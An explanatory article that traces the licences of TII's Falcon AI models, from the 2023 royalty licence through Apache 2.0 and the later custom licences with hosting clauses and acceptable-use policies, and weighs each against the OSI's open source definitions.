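# Are TII's Falcon licences open source? Their history and their critics

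## What must an AI model offer to count as open source?

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government and the maker of Falcon, a family of AI models that anyone can download. Most of them are large language models, systems that produce text after training on very large amounts of it. TII has released Falcon models since 2023 and usually calls them open source, though its wording wavers. On its Falcon website, TII writes that it decided to "open source or open access" all of them, and it describes Falcon 180B as open access. The licences have varied more than the label. The main releases are listed here with their terms (40B stands for 40 billion parameters, the numbers inside the model):

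- May 2023, Falcon 40B: the Falcon LLM License 1.0, with royalties for commercial users. TII soon replaced it with Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence.
- September 2023, Falcon 180B: the Falcon 180B License, TII's own text, under which companies need separate permission to host the model as a shared service.
- May 2024, Falcon 2 11B: a custom TII licence with an acceptable-use policy, which is a binding list of forbidden uses.
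- August 2024, Falcon Mamba 7B: a custom TII licence, also with an acceptable-use policy.
- December 2024, Falcon 3: the TII Falcon License, a general text that TII can apply to any model, again with an acceptable-use policy.
- May 2025, Falcon-H1: the TII Falcon License.

TII has since added smaller and more specialised models, including Falcon H1R 7B for reasoning and Falcon-Emirati for Emirati Arabic. Its website gives licence notes only for Falcon 3 and older models, so readers have to check a newer model's download page for its terms.

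Whether any of these licences is open source depends on who defines the term. The usual authority is the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains a definition for software licences and approves licences under it. In 2024 it added a definition for AI systems. The label has legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for open source AI. In the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), its policy analyst Jordan Maris warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become a marketing term. Critics call it openwashing when a company presents a product as open source but withholds freedoms or materials that the term implies. The OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists combating openwashing as one reason for having a definition.

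### Weights, training code and training data

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and a comparatively short program called inference code can run the model on their own machines. They can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Training data is the material the model learns from. Falcon 40B was trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. Training code is the software the developers used to filter this material and then adjust the weights.

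A developer can publish a model's weights, code or data and keep the rest back. Open weights are weights that anyone can download, whatever their licence and even if the code and data are secret. The Open Source Initiative regards them as an advance on fully closed models but lists what they leave out. With the weights alone, outsiders cannot repeat the training, find the stage at which a bias entered, or judge how representative the data was. Their improvements tend to be limited to fine-tuning.

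A licence for weights therefore gives users less than a licence for software. A programmer who has the source code of an ordinary program can read it, change it and rebuild the program, and an open licence makes all of that lawful. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of the Linux kernel, which people wrote, other people can read, and anyone can reliably rebuild from the source. Weights can't be read like source code, so even if their licence permits every modification, the user can't see what went into the model or rebuild it with one ingredient changed.

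The law has also not yet settled whether copyright covers model weights, which no person wrote. The OSI takes no position on this, but asks developers who distribute weights to state explicitly that the weights are freely available to all.

### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) is a list of ten criteria for the terms on which people distribute software. It grew out of the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a Linux-based operating system, and the current version, 1.9, dates from March 2007. A licence has to meet all ten. These are the ones that matter most for Falcon's licences:

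- Free redistribution (criterion 1): the licence may not stop anyone from selling the software, or giving it away, as one part of a bundle of programs from several sources. It may not demand a royalty or any other fee for such a sale.
- Derived works (criterion 3): people must be free to modify the software and make new works from it, and to distribute these on the same terms as the original.
- No discrimination against persons or groups (criterion 5): the licence may not shut out any person or any group of persons.
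- No discrimination against fields of endeavour (criterion 6): the licence may not keep anyone from using the program for a particular kind of activity. The OSI's two examples are business and genetic research.
- Distribution of the licence (criterion 7): everyone who receives a copy receives the same rights with it, and nobody has to conclude a further licence to enjoy them.

The ban on royalties is worded narrowly and concerns fees on copies that somebody sells in a bundle. A royalty on companies that earn money by using a program conflicts more directly with criterion 6. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says the main purpose of that criterion is to prevent "license traps" that keep open source out of commerce. It says criterion 7 is meant to prevent software from being closed by indirect means, such as a non-disclosure agreement.

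The criteria make no exception for harmful uses. The annotations come closest when they discuss American export controls. A conforming licence may remind users that they have to obey these laws, but it may not include the restrictions in its own conditions. A user who breaks the law answers to the state in either case, but if the licence repeats the prohibition, the user also answers to the licensor and can lose the right to the software. An acceptable-use policy has this effect even if it bans only what is already illegal.

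Criterion 2 requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. This is easy to apply to software, but it was not obvious what the preferred form of a language model would be. The OSI's later definition began as an attempt to answer that question.

### What Apache 2.0 grants and what it requires

TII adopted Apache 2.0 for Falcon 40B and describes its Falcon 180B License as "based on" it. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) is OSI-approved and is one of the most common open source licences. It gives every user a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright licence to copy the work, build on it, show it in public, sublicense it and distribute it with or without changes. Users also receive a licence to the contributors' relevant patents, which ends if they sue, claiming that the work infringes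 a patent.

The Apache License 2.0 places its duties on people who redistribute the work. They must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed, and keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices. If the work came with a NOTICE file of credits, they must pass on those credits too. The licence requires no royalty, forbids no particular uses, and lets companies sell access to the work over the internet without extra permission. The grant is irrevocable, so a developer who adopts stricter terms for its next model cannot take back the rights in an earlier one from users who comply with the licence.

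However, Apache 2.0 does not require developers who publish a model's weights to publish its training code or data too. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for those tagged "open" or "open source", and examined about 20,000 of them. In a talk printed in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), Toscano reported that nearly 60 per cent had no licence and about 23 per cent used Apache 2.0. These figures are rough because the search results were noisy. A small but growing share had custom licences, many of which borrow the language of open source but restrict use.

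### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a drafting process with more than 100 participants from 27 countries. Under the definition, an AI system is open source if its terms and the way it is released give people four freedoms. People must be free to use the system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", to study how it works and inspect its parts, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it for any purpose, with or without changes. These legal requirements are close to those of the older Open Source Definition, and a clause that reserves hosting or forbids certain uses conflicts with both for the same reason.

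The new part concerns materials. People can exercise the freedoms only if they have the preferred form for making modifications, and for machine learning the OSI decided that this consists of:

- Data information: a description of the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, on OSI-approved terms.
- Code: the complete source code for training and running the system, under OSI-approved licences. This covers the programs that processed and filtered the data, the settings used in training, and supporting tools such as the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.
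- Parameters: the weights and other configuration settings, on OSI-approved terms.

The OSI uses "terms" for parameters and "licences" for code because it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights, and some other legal instrument may turn out to be the right one. Like code licences, the terms for parameters must secure all four freedoms before the OSI will approve them, according to its FAQ.

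These requirements apply even if a developer calls only its weights open source and makes no claim for the whole system. Under the OSI's definition, "open source weights" must come with the data information and the code used to produce them. Weights released under Apache 2.0 with nothing else therefore have an open source licence but are not open source weights in the OSI's sense.

In 2025 Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, called open source a binary threshold and rejected the common description of openness in AI as a spectrum. Volunteers tested the criteria on existing systems during the drafting. Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from AI2, T5 from Google, and Amber and CrystalCoder from LLM360 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and the Grok model from X failed. Falcon fell between the two groups, apparently because of its legal terms. The OSI does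 not treat these results as certification. It reviews legal documents and never individual AI systems, so there is no official register in which to look up a Falcon model.

### Data information and the dispute over training data

Data information must describe all the data the developers used, but it does not always include the data itself. It has to cover where the data came from, what it contains, how the developers obtained and selected it, and how they labelled, processed and filtered it. They must also list the data that is publicly available and the data that third parties supply, whether free or for a fee, and say where to get each.

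The OSI doesn't require developers to publish all their training data, mostly for legal reasons. Patients may let developers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to have those records published. European copyright law lets developers train on some protected works but doesn't give them the right to redistribute those works. Copyright law also varies by country, so a dataset may be legal to publish in one country but not in another. For data that nobody can share, the OSI asks for a description detailed enough that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

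The OSI's documents are not fully consistent on whether developers must release training data that they could share. The definition calls for a complete description of the data and a list of the public sources. The OSI's answers to common questions go further and require developers to share any training data that others may lawfully copy and pass on. The 2025 report also puts the complete training data first and accepts detailed information only where distribution is impossible. A developer who could publish a dataset but prefers to publish a description of it can therefore cite the wording of the definition, although the OSI's own commentary supports releasing the data.

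Critics think that even the stricter reading lets developers withhold too much. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, argued that the training data is a neural network's source code, because it programs the model, and that a definition which lets developers withhold it makes no sense. FOSS Force (2025) found two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, still unconvinced a year after the release. The site listed the lack of an open data requirement among the main complaints, along with the worry that applying the term to AI at all would dilute it. OpenForum Europe was more favourable. Its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* judged the spirit of the text clear and sensible, but expected that parts of it would need more work.

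The OSI replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its training data. Toscano supports this, finding that most developers start from an existing model and few build one from scratch. But the four freedoms also include studying a system, and the OSI grants that training data is important for that. A researcher who wants to know whether a model saw a certain document, or why it has a certain bias, can do less with a description of the training data than with the data itself. Schneier's comparison with source code is therefore stronger for people who want to examine a model than for people who want to adapt one.

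The OSI has not revised the definition since 2024, and version 1.0 is still current in December 2026, but it is considering whether to revise it. According to the OSI's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*, the programme of its new research fellow, Toscano, includes "an exploration of potential updates or revisions". In October 2026 the OSI began a series of small discussion meetings, the *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), where participants can give their views on the definition's future. It reported on the first meeting on 10 November and has not announced a new version.

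A Falcon release can be judged on its licence or as a whole AI system. The licence is open source if its terms for the weights meet the ten criteria of the Open Source Definition. The system is open source under the Open Source AI Definition only if the weights have OSI-approved terms and the developer also publishes the training code and information about the training data. A model can therefore have an open source licence without being an open source AI system, but a model with a restrictive licence meets neither definition, however much code and data its developer publishes.

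## What did the first Falcon 40B licence demand, and why did TII drop it?

TII launched Falcon 40B on 25 May 2023 as "open source for research and commercial use", under a licence that it replaced six days later. TII contrasted Falcon with most other language models, whose licences allowed only non-commercial use, in the official announcement, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute launches open source Falcon 40B AI model*. It promised access for researchers and for small and medium-sized companies, and did not mention royalties. The press repeated the description. Lisa Barrington of Reuters reported that Abu Dhabi was making the model "available open source", and Gulf Business headlined its article *Abu Dhabi's TII unveils its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023).

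TII (2023) set out the terms in a separate file, the Falcon LLM License 1.0, which it wrote by modifying Apache 2.0. TII stated that the licence covered only six Falcon models: Falcon-40B, Falcon-7B, an "Instruct" version of each that follows instructions, and the research models Falcon-RW-7B and Falcon-RW-1B.

TII kept much of Apache's wording but removed "no-charge" and "royalty-free" from the main grant. It put similar words in a separate clause (2.2) that excludes commercial users.

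### Permission and royalties

Under section 8.1, anyone who wanted to use a Falcon model commercially had to apply to TII in writing for permission. Commercial use meant any use that brought in revenue directly attributable to the model, or a new use that the user could reasonably expect to bring in such revenue. There was no minimum amount. TII set no deadline for its answer and did not limit its grounds for refusal. In section 5.2, it promised not to unreasonably withhold approval when users asked to reword a publicity statement, but it made no such promise about commercial use.

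TII's summary of the licence left this requirement out. TII's *Update license info to Apache 2.0*, an edit to the Falcon-7B download page, preserves the summary's text. Under the summary, commercial users owed no royalties if their attributable revenue was below $1 million a year, and otherwise should make a commercial agreement with TII. A start-up that read only the summary could easily have thought it was free to start selling.

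Companies that received permission came under the royalty rules of section 8.2. TII set the rate for each company as a percentage of revenue, and the rate was 10% unless the written permission named another. Every year, on the anniversary of the permission, the company had to report all the revenue of the past 12 months that came directly or indirectly from the model. If this was more than $1 million, it had 30 days to pay the royalty on the part above $1 million. At the default rate:

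| Attributable revenue in the year | Part above $1 million | Royalty at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | none | none |
| $1.5 million | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| $3 million | $2 million | $200,000 |
| $10 million | $9 million | $900,000 |

*Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the charge as a 10 per cent fee for users whose commercial applications earned more than $1 million, but did not mention that the first million was exempt. Without the exemption, the company with $3 million of revenue would have paid $300,000 instead of $200,000.

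The royalty was a share of revenue, not profit, so a company could owe it in a year when it lost money. Indirect revenue was also hard to measure. If a company added a Falcon chatbot to a product it already sold, some of the product's sales might have been due to the chatbot, but the licence gave no method for calculating how much.

### Duties on modified models

Non-commercial users could modify Falcon and share the result without asking, but section 4.3 required them to share it under the same, unaltered licence. Open source licences such as the GNU General Public License contain a similar duty, known as copyleft or share-alike. TII's version was broader than many because it counted making a model available to others "via any means" as distribution. Someone who ran a modified Falcon on a public website therefore had to apply the licence even if visitors could not download the weights. Commercial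 users with TII's permission could set their own terms for their modifications (section 4.2).

Non-commercial users who shared a modified model also had to publish its "source", which TII defined to include the datasets used for training and fine-tuning. This definition matches Schneier's later argument about training data. A university group that fine-tuned Falcon-7B on its own collection of texts and released the result, for example, would have had to offer those texts for free download. TII did not take on the same duty for Falcon itself. It classed a trained model as "object" form, the counterpart of a compiled program, and released Falcon only in that form.

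All users had to credit TII. Section 5.1 required any public statement about a derivative work to say prominently that it "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". Under section 5.3, TII could also make reasonable requests about the wording and prominence of such references.

The licence also covered some models that contained none of Falcon's weights, because it counted any machine learning model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative work. If a developer trained a new, smaller model on 100,000 practice conversations written by Falcon-40B, they needed TII's permission to sell it and owed royalties above the threshold. A developer who only wanted to share the model had to use TII's licence. Models trained on the outputs of a derivative work also counted, so these duties could pass from one model to the next indefinitely.

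TII might have found this hard to enforce. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the OSI's forum about a similar clause in another draft licence, participants noted that copyright law does not clearly treat a model trained on another model's outputs as a derivative work. One participant argued that the duty could still be contractual, since people who download a model accept its licence. But a contract doesn't bind someone who collected the outputs from public web pages and never saw the licence. The licensor would also have to prove that the new model was trained on its model's outputs, which is expensive.

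### Conflicts with the Open Source Definition

The licence's rules on commercial use conflict with at least three of the ten criteria in the Open Source Definition. The clearest conflict is with criterion 6, which forbids restrictions on fields of endeavour, including business. Requiring permission for commercial use would break this criterion even if TII charged no royalty. Commercial users also needed a separate written grant from TII, contrary to criterion 7, which rules out additional licences. The royalty conflicts with criterion 1, which forbids royalties on copies sold in a bundle. Section 4.1 let anyone distribute copies of Falcon, but a company that sold them earned attributable revenue, so it needed permission and could owe a royalty.

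The Open Source Initiative (OSI) applied the same standard to Meta's Llama 2 later in 2023. It wrote in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions", a description that also fits the Falcon LLM License 1.0.

The share-alike duty does not in itself conflict with criterion 3, which only requires that people may distribute modified versions on the original terms. The clause on outputs is harder to judge. Participants in the forum discussion mostly doubted that such a clause breaks criterion 6, but they were less sure about criterion 9, which forbids a licence from restricting other software distributed alongside the licensed program. One compared the clause to graphics software whose maker claims licensing rights over every picture drawn with it, which nobody would accept as open source. Another answered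 that a model trained to imitate a second model depends on it much more closely than a picture depends on a drawing program. They did not reach a consensus. However, the clause they discussed only required the same licence, while TII also demanded permission and royalties for commercial use of such models, which conflicts with criterion 6 in any case.

Anyone who opened the file could see these terms. In the introductory note, TII asked people to read carefully because the licence was "different to other 'open source' licenses you may have encountered previously", and it mentioned the royalties in the next sentence. The inner quotation marks are TII's. "Other" suggests that TII still counted its licence as open source in some sense, although the note shows that it knew the terms were unusual. The launch announcement had no such warning.

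### The switch to Apache 2.0

TII's *falcon-7b Commit History* (2023), the public record of changes to that model's files, dates the licence file to 25 May. On 30 May a Hugging Face employee with the username julien-c labelled the main model's page with the custom licence (julien-c, 2023, *license*). The next day julien-c changed the label to Apache 2.0, and TII deleted Falcon-7B's old licence file and rewrote that model's page to offer it for commercial use "without any royalties or restrictions". The record shows no new upload of Falcon-7B's weights after April, so people who downloaded the model in June got the same weights as those who downloaded it in the first week, but on much better terms.

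TII moved all six models to Apache 2.0, though its press release named only Falcon 40B. The pages of Falcon-40B-Instruct, Falcon-RW-7B and Falcon-RW-1B carry the Apache label, and DeepLearning.AI listed Falcon-7B-Instruct among the versions available under Apache 2.0. For a time, some of the pages had an Apache label but still contained the old licence file. In *Ambiguous License*, a user named jdpressman asked which licence applied. TII answered that it was Apache 2.0 and promised to remove what was left of the old licence that day.

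In *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), TII said it was switching licences "in response to global demand for inclusive access to AI" and to encourage collaboration among developers, researchers and businesses. It also expected the change to help users start projects faster and manage licences more easily. Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed TII's AI Cross-Center Unit, said that waiving the royalties "promotes inclusive tech advancements for a cohesive society". TII did not say it had made a mistake, nor did it mention the rule on permission, which the switch to Apache 2.0 also removed.

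There are two possible explanations for the change, but both are guesses. Complaints from developers may have forced it, since TII acted within a week and "global demand" could be a polite name for complaints. TII has not said so, and DeepLearning.AI reported the quick reversal without giving a reason. TII may also have been responding to competition. On its download page, it compared Falcon-7B with MPT-7B and RedPajama, two models that companies could already use under Apache 2.0. A royalty would have made Falcon less attractive than these rivals even if nobody had complained.

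### Why users keep their Apache rights

TII returned to custom terms with Falcon 180B in September 2023. A user asked in the Hugging Face discussion *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* whether this was allowed, since the new model might be based on Falcon 40B and would then have to share its licence. Another user replied that Apache 2.0 is not a copyleft licence, so it lets people release derived models on other terms. TII also needs no licence for its own work and can choose new terms for each model. The only limit, according to this user, was that TII could not revoke a licence it had already granted.

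TII has no practical way to bring back the royalty for Falcon 40B, because Apache 2.0's grant is irrevocable. TII could delete the model from Hugging Face or offer it to newcomers on stricter terms, but a company that already has a copy under Apache 2.0 could go on using, modifying and selling it as long as it followed the licence's conditions. That company could also give copies to others, who would receive the same rights.

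Like Apache 2.0, the first licence was perpetual and irrevocable, but it gave commercial users far fewer rights. Anyone who downloaded Falcon in its first week can avoid the old terms by downloading the same model again under Apache 2.0.

### The accusation on the OSI's forum

The abandoned licence came up again in a thread titled "Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi pretending to have 'Open Source'" on the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum. The forum's topic list dates the thread 22 January 2025 and appears to run in order of creation, which would mean that someone opened it between 16 and 22 January. The thread drew three replies and is not an OSI ruling.

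The thread reproduces the licence that TII published in May 2023, including its royalty terms. TII had stopped using those terms more than 19 months before January 2025, and by then all six models they once covered were under Apache 2.0. The accusation is fair for the launch week, when TII advertised Falcon 40B as open source and charged companies for using it, but it relied on the wrong document to describe what TII was offering in 2025. TII's newest models then were the Falcon 3 family, released a month earlier, and its *Falcon 3* announcement names the TII Falcon License as their licence. That licence has no connection with the 2023 royalty scheme, but unlike Apache 2.0, it contains an acceptable-use policy.

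## What have Falcon's custom licences restricted since Falcon 180B?

TII went back to writing its own terms in September 2023, about three months after moving Falcon 40B to Apache 2.0. The new licence covered only Falcon 180B, a much larger model. TII (2024) has since posted it on the same web page as the licences for Falcon 2 11B, Falcon Mamba 7B and later models. TII adapted all four licences from Apache 2.0, and none of them restores the royalty on ordinary commercial use.

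The Falcon 180B License added two restrictions to Apache 2.0. Companies needed separate permission to host the model for others, and every user had to follow an acceptable-use policy. In the introductory note, TII replaced "open source", the term it had used in May 2023, with "open access" and warned that hosted services might need a separate licence. TII dropped the hosting restriction in May 2024 but has kept the acceptable-use policy for its main language models.

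### The hosting clause

Section 9.1 of the Falcon 180B License defines hosting use as offering third parties "shared instances or managed services" based on the model, through an inference or fine-tuning API. An inference API lets a customer's software send text to a model on the provider's machines and receive the model's answer. A fine-tuning API lets the customer send examples, which the provider uses to train the model.

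Hosted access was an important market for a model of Falcon 180B's size. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 360 gigabytes of memory, several times what a single data-centre chip had in 2023. Most small companies would have found it easier to pay for access to someone else's copy than to run their own.

Under section 9.2, applications and finished products that use the model in the background do not count as hosting use. For hosting use, section 9.3 withholds the licence and requires the provider to apply to TII in writing. If TII agrees, section 9.4 puts the provider under a separate licence. TII set no deadline for its answer and published no criteria or prices. It could charge approved hosting providers because section 2.2 excludes them from the promise of royalty-free use.

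Section 4.1(b) also requires anyone who distributes Falcon 180B or a modified version to include the hosting restriction as an enforceable term in their own licence or contract. The clause refers to hosting restrictions "as set out in Section 8", but section 8 is about trademarks, and TII evidently meant section 9. The error probably makes little difference, since section 4.1(c) requires distributors to give every recipient a copy of the whole licence, including section 9.

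### Four cases

TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the hosting clause applies to several common business arrangements. The table applies those answers to four cases and compares them with the later licences, which have no hosting clause.

| Use of the model | Falcon 180B License | Later custom licences |
|---|---|---|
| A firm sells a chatbot that runs on its own servers | Allowed | Allowed |
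| A firm rents servers and runs a dedicated copy for its own use | Allowed | Allowed |
| A provider sells many customers access to one shared copy and charges per token | Needs a separate licence | Allowed |
| A provider sells shared API access to a fine-tuned version | Needs a separate licence | Allowed |

The chatbot is allowed because its customers buy an application, not direct access to the model. In the second case, the cloud company only leases computing power, which TII states the licence does not prevent. The clause was written to control the third case. Fine-tuning makes no difference in the fourth case, because section 9.1 expressly includes fine-tuned versions.

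The FAQ describes the restriction more narrowly than the licence does. According to the FAQ, the licence restricts only shared instances, but section 9.1 also covers managed services. That would include a provider that set up and maintained a separate copy of Falcon 180B for one bank and let the bank use it through an API. The FAQ also refers to "monetizing" access, but section 9.1 does not mention money, so a university that gave outside researchers free use of a shared copy would seem to need permission too. TII tells readers to rely on the full licence, so providers in either position would have been wise to ask first.

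NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct* describes the kind of service that the later licences allow. NVIDIA offers a Falcon 3 model through its own API on a trial basis, cites the TII Falcon License and credits TII. It may have a private agreement with TII, but the licence does not require one. NVIDIA's additional terms limit the service to research and development, so its API users have narrower rights than people who download the model from TII.

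### Tarkowski's critique

Alek Tarkowski called the hosting clause anti-competitive in *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute*, an opinion piece published by the European think tank Open Future in October 2023. He considered Meta's release of Llama 2 a prime case of openwashing and thought Falcon followed a similar pattern, because TII talked about opening its models while adding terms that broke the open source standard. He also found "open access" a confusing label, since it usually refers to academic articles that anyone can read for free.

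The charge of openwashing is weaker against Falcon 180B than it would have been against the first Falcon 40B release, because TII called Falcon 180B "open access", not "open source". Tarkowski complained that the documentation did not explain what TII had added to the usual open source terms. The FAQ does explain the hosting restriction, but it is undated and may postdate his article.

Tarkowski accepted that each restriction makes the licence incompatible with the Open Source Definition, but argued that they "must be considered separately". He saw limits on harmful uses, which the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) project had popularised, as an important attempt to deal with the risks of AI. He thought the hosting clause was more controversial because it gave TII control over who could sell access to the model. He expected it to limit business use significantly but to have little effect on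 researchers and amateurs who ran the model themselves.

His wider concern was that a few cloud companies own most of the computers needed to train and run large models. Publishing a model may bring those companies more customers without making anyone less dependent on them. This argument could also support a hosting clause, which stops cloud companies from selling a publicly funded model without its maker's consent. But TII could still choose which companies to approve, so its clause did not necessarily make the market more open.

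Tarkowski suggested that the clause protected Amazon. TII had trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered the model to its customers without appearing to be bound by the clause. This was an inference, and Open Future acknowledged having no public information about the partnership. A more ordinary explanation is that AWS obtained a separate licence, which any provider could apply for. Another is that each customer ran a dedicated copy on rented machines, which needed no special permission from TII.

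### The licences after Falcon 180B

TII left the hosting clause out of the Falcon 2 11B licence of May 2024, along with the duty to pass it on and the warning in the introductory note. TII gives no reason on its licence page. It may have done so because the clause was worth less for a model with 11 billion parameters, which many companies could run themselves. TII also included a sentence (section 4.2) that lets developers put their own terms on their modifications, as long as they otherwise comply with the licence. The posted copy of the Falcon 180B License has no such sentence.

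The Falcon Mamba 7B licence of August 2024 is the same text with a different model name. In December 2024, TII stopped writing a new licence for every model and introduced the TII Falcon License. It applies to any "Relevant Model", meaning any AI model that TII releases with a copyright notice naming this licence. TII used it first for Falcon 3, then for Falcon-H1 in May 2025 and Falcon H1R 7B in January 2026.

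All these licences, including the one for Falcon 180B, require developers to credit TII in public statements about models they derive from Falcon. The required wording referred to "Falcon LLM technology" until December 2024, when it changed to "artificial intelligence technology", which also suits models that do not work with language. Developers may ask to change the wording, and TII promises not to refuse unreasonably.

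The page for TII's *Falcon-H1-7B-Base* calls the model's licence the "Falcon-LLM License", and *Falcon3-7B-Instruct* has a similar label. Both closely resemble the name of the abandoned May 2023 licence, the Falcon LLM License 1.0, but Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* identifies the Falcon-H1 licence as the TII Falcon License. A company that searches for the name on the download page could find the 2023 text and wrongly conclude that it owes TII a royalty.

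### The acceptable-use policy

The policy is short. Under TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), users of Falcon 180B may not use the model or anything derived from it:

- in a way that violates any applicable law or regulation, from local to international;
- to exploit or harm minors or other living beings, or to attempt to;
- to generate or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others;
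- to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others.

Some of these bans go well beyond what the law usually forbids. The second covers harm to "living beings in any way", which would include planning pest control if read literally. The fourth would cover a harsh but truthful restaurant review if "disparage" has its everyday meaning. TII may never object to such uses, but the policy has no exceptions for them.

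Section 5.2 of each licence extends the policy to the model's outputs, which may not be used, directly or indirectly, to create other works for a forbidden purpose. For example, if someone trains another model on insulting messages written by Falcon 3 in order to harass a colleague, they break the licence even though the second model contains none of Falcon's weights. This restriction is much narrower than the rule of May 2023, which treated every model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative work. The later definitions no longer mention such models, so a developer who trains one for an acceptable purpose can probably sell it without asking TII.

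Section 4.1(a) also requires anyone who distributes a Falcon model or a modified version to include the policy's restrictions as enforceable terms in their agreement with recipients. A company that fine-tunes Falcon-H1 and publishes the result has to bind its users to the policy, and a second company that modifies this version has to do the same. Section 5.1 makes users responsible for people who use the model on their behalf, such as employees and contractors.

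### TII's power to change the policy

Under section 5.3, TII may update the policy "from time to time", and users should keep checking its web address to make sure they still comply. The licences define the policy as the latest version on TII's website. They do not require TII to notify users of changes or give them time to adjust, and they do not limit what TII may add.

This worried users soon after the Falcon 180B release. In the Hugging Face thread *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, the user wrh00 asked what the modified licence meant and what had motivated it. A later comment asked whether TII could nullify the licence by changing the policy at any time. Someone also suggested that TII might bring back royalties once people were comfortable with the model. Another reply called the text a "custom proprietary EULA" (end-user licence agreement).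 In *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, a participant was disappointed by the return to restrictive licensing. A critic warned that TII could put a successful company out of business by adding one line to the policy, and considered this worse than the first Falcon 40B licence. Neither thread has a reply recognisably from TII, although TII had answered jdpressman's question about the Falcon 40B licence earlier that year.

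The objection is strongest where TII adds a new ban. The copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable, but TII grants it "subject to the terms and conditions", and one of these is compliance with the current policy. If TII banned the use of Falcon in medical products, a company selling such a product would have to stop or risk losing the protection of the licence. It is less clear that TII could reintroduce royalties this way. Section 2.2 makes use free for everyone except approved hosting providers, and a fee is hard to describe as a rule about acceptable uses. The licences also do not set out what happens after a breach. Their only termination clause concerns users who sue over patents.

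TII does not appear to have used this power to widen the list. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) sets out the versions of September 2023, May 2024, August 2024 and December 2024 on one page. All four word the bans identically and differ only in the names of the models and licences. The page has no record of edits, so a change that TII made and later reversed would not show. The TII Falcon License still gives TII this power. When Falcon H1R 7B came out in January 2026, The Decoder's *Abu Dhabi's TII claims its Falcon H1R 7B reasoning model matches rivals* noted that the licence allowed commercial use but that TII could update the policy at any time.

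### The 2026 releases

TII has used more than one licence for its 2026 models. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) describes Falcon H1R 7B as "an open-source model under the Falcon TII License", another version of the licence's name. The model therefore comes with the acceptable-use policy.

TII released two image models in the spring under more generous terms. Falcon Perception finds and outlines objects in a picture from a written description, and Falcon OCR turns images of documents into text. The download pages for TII's *Falcon Perception* and *Falcon-OCR* both give the licence as Apache 2.0, so companies can host either model or use it for any purpose without accepting TII's policy or including its set credit line.

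Other websites are less reliable on this point. Software vendor Mixpeek's page *Falcon-OCR* lists the model's licence as "TII Falcon License 2.0", but TII's licence page contains no text of that name, and TII's own label for the model is better evidence. An earlier article, Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII launches Arabic version of its Falcon LLM*, stated that all Falcon models were open source under the TII Falcon License. This was already wrong, because Falcon 40B was under Apache 2.0 and Falcon 180B had its own licence.

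The licence terms of the newest models are harder to establish. In October 2026 TII announced Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter language model for the Emirati dialect, and Falcon ASR, which transcribes speech in Arabic and four European languages. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), a newspaper report on the launch, says Falcon-Emirati will be available through TII's Falcon Chat service, but does not mention a licence or a download for either model. It also says Falcon-Emirati beat every open source model in a test of the dialect, but does not call Falcon-Emirati itself open source.

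It is therefore unclear whether the public can download the weights of these two models. Middle East AI News reported that an earlier TII model, Falcon Arabic, was not available for download when TII announced it in 2025. TII developed Falcon-Emirati from its Falcon-H1 Arabic model, but this does not establish which licence Falcon-Emirati has. If TII offers Falcon-Emirati only through Falcon Chat, the model does not even have open weights.

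## Which Falcon releases meet the OSI's definitions?

None of TII's main language models clearly meets the Open Source AI Definition. Of the six releases in the table, only Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0 has an open source licence. The second column shows whether each licence is open source, and the other columns show what TII has published.

| Release | Legal terms | Weights | Training code | Data information |
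|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B, first licence | Fail: permission and royalties for commercial use | Public | Described later, apparently not released | Main papers came later |
| Falcon 40B, Apache 2.0 | Pass | Public | Described, apparently not released | Detailed for web data, thinner for the rest; sample released |
| Falcon 180B | Fail: hosting clause and acceptable-use policy | Public | Described, apparently not released | Same as Falcon 40B |
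| Falcon 2 11B | Fail: acceptable-use policy | Public | Unknown | Unknown |
| Falcon 3 | Fail: acceptable-use policy | Public | Unknown | Unknown |
| Falcon-H1 | Fail: acceptable-use policy | Public | None found | Partly described; extent unknown |

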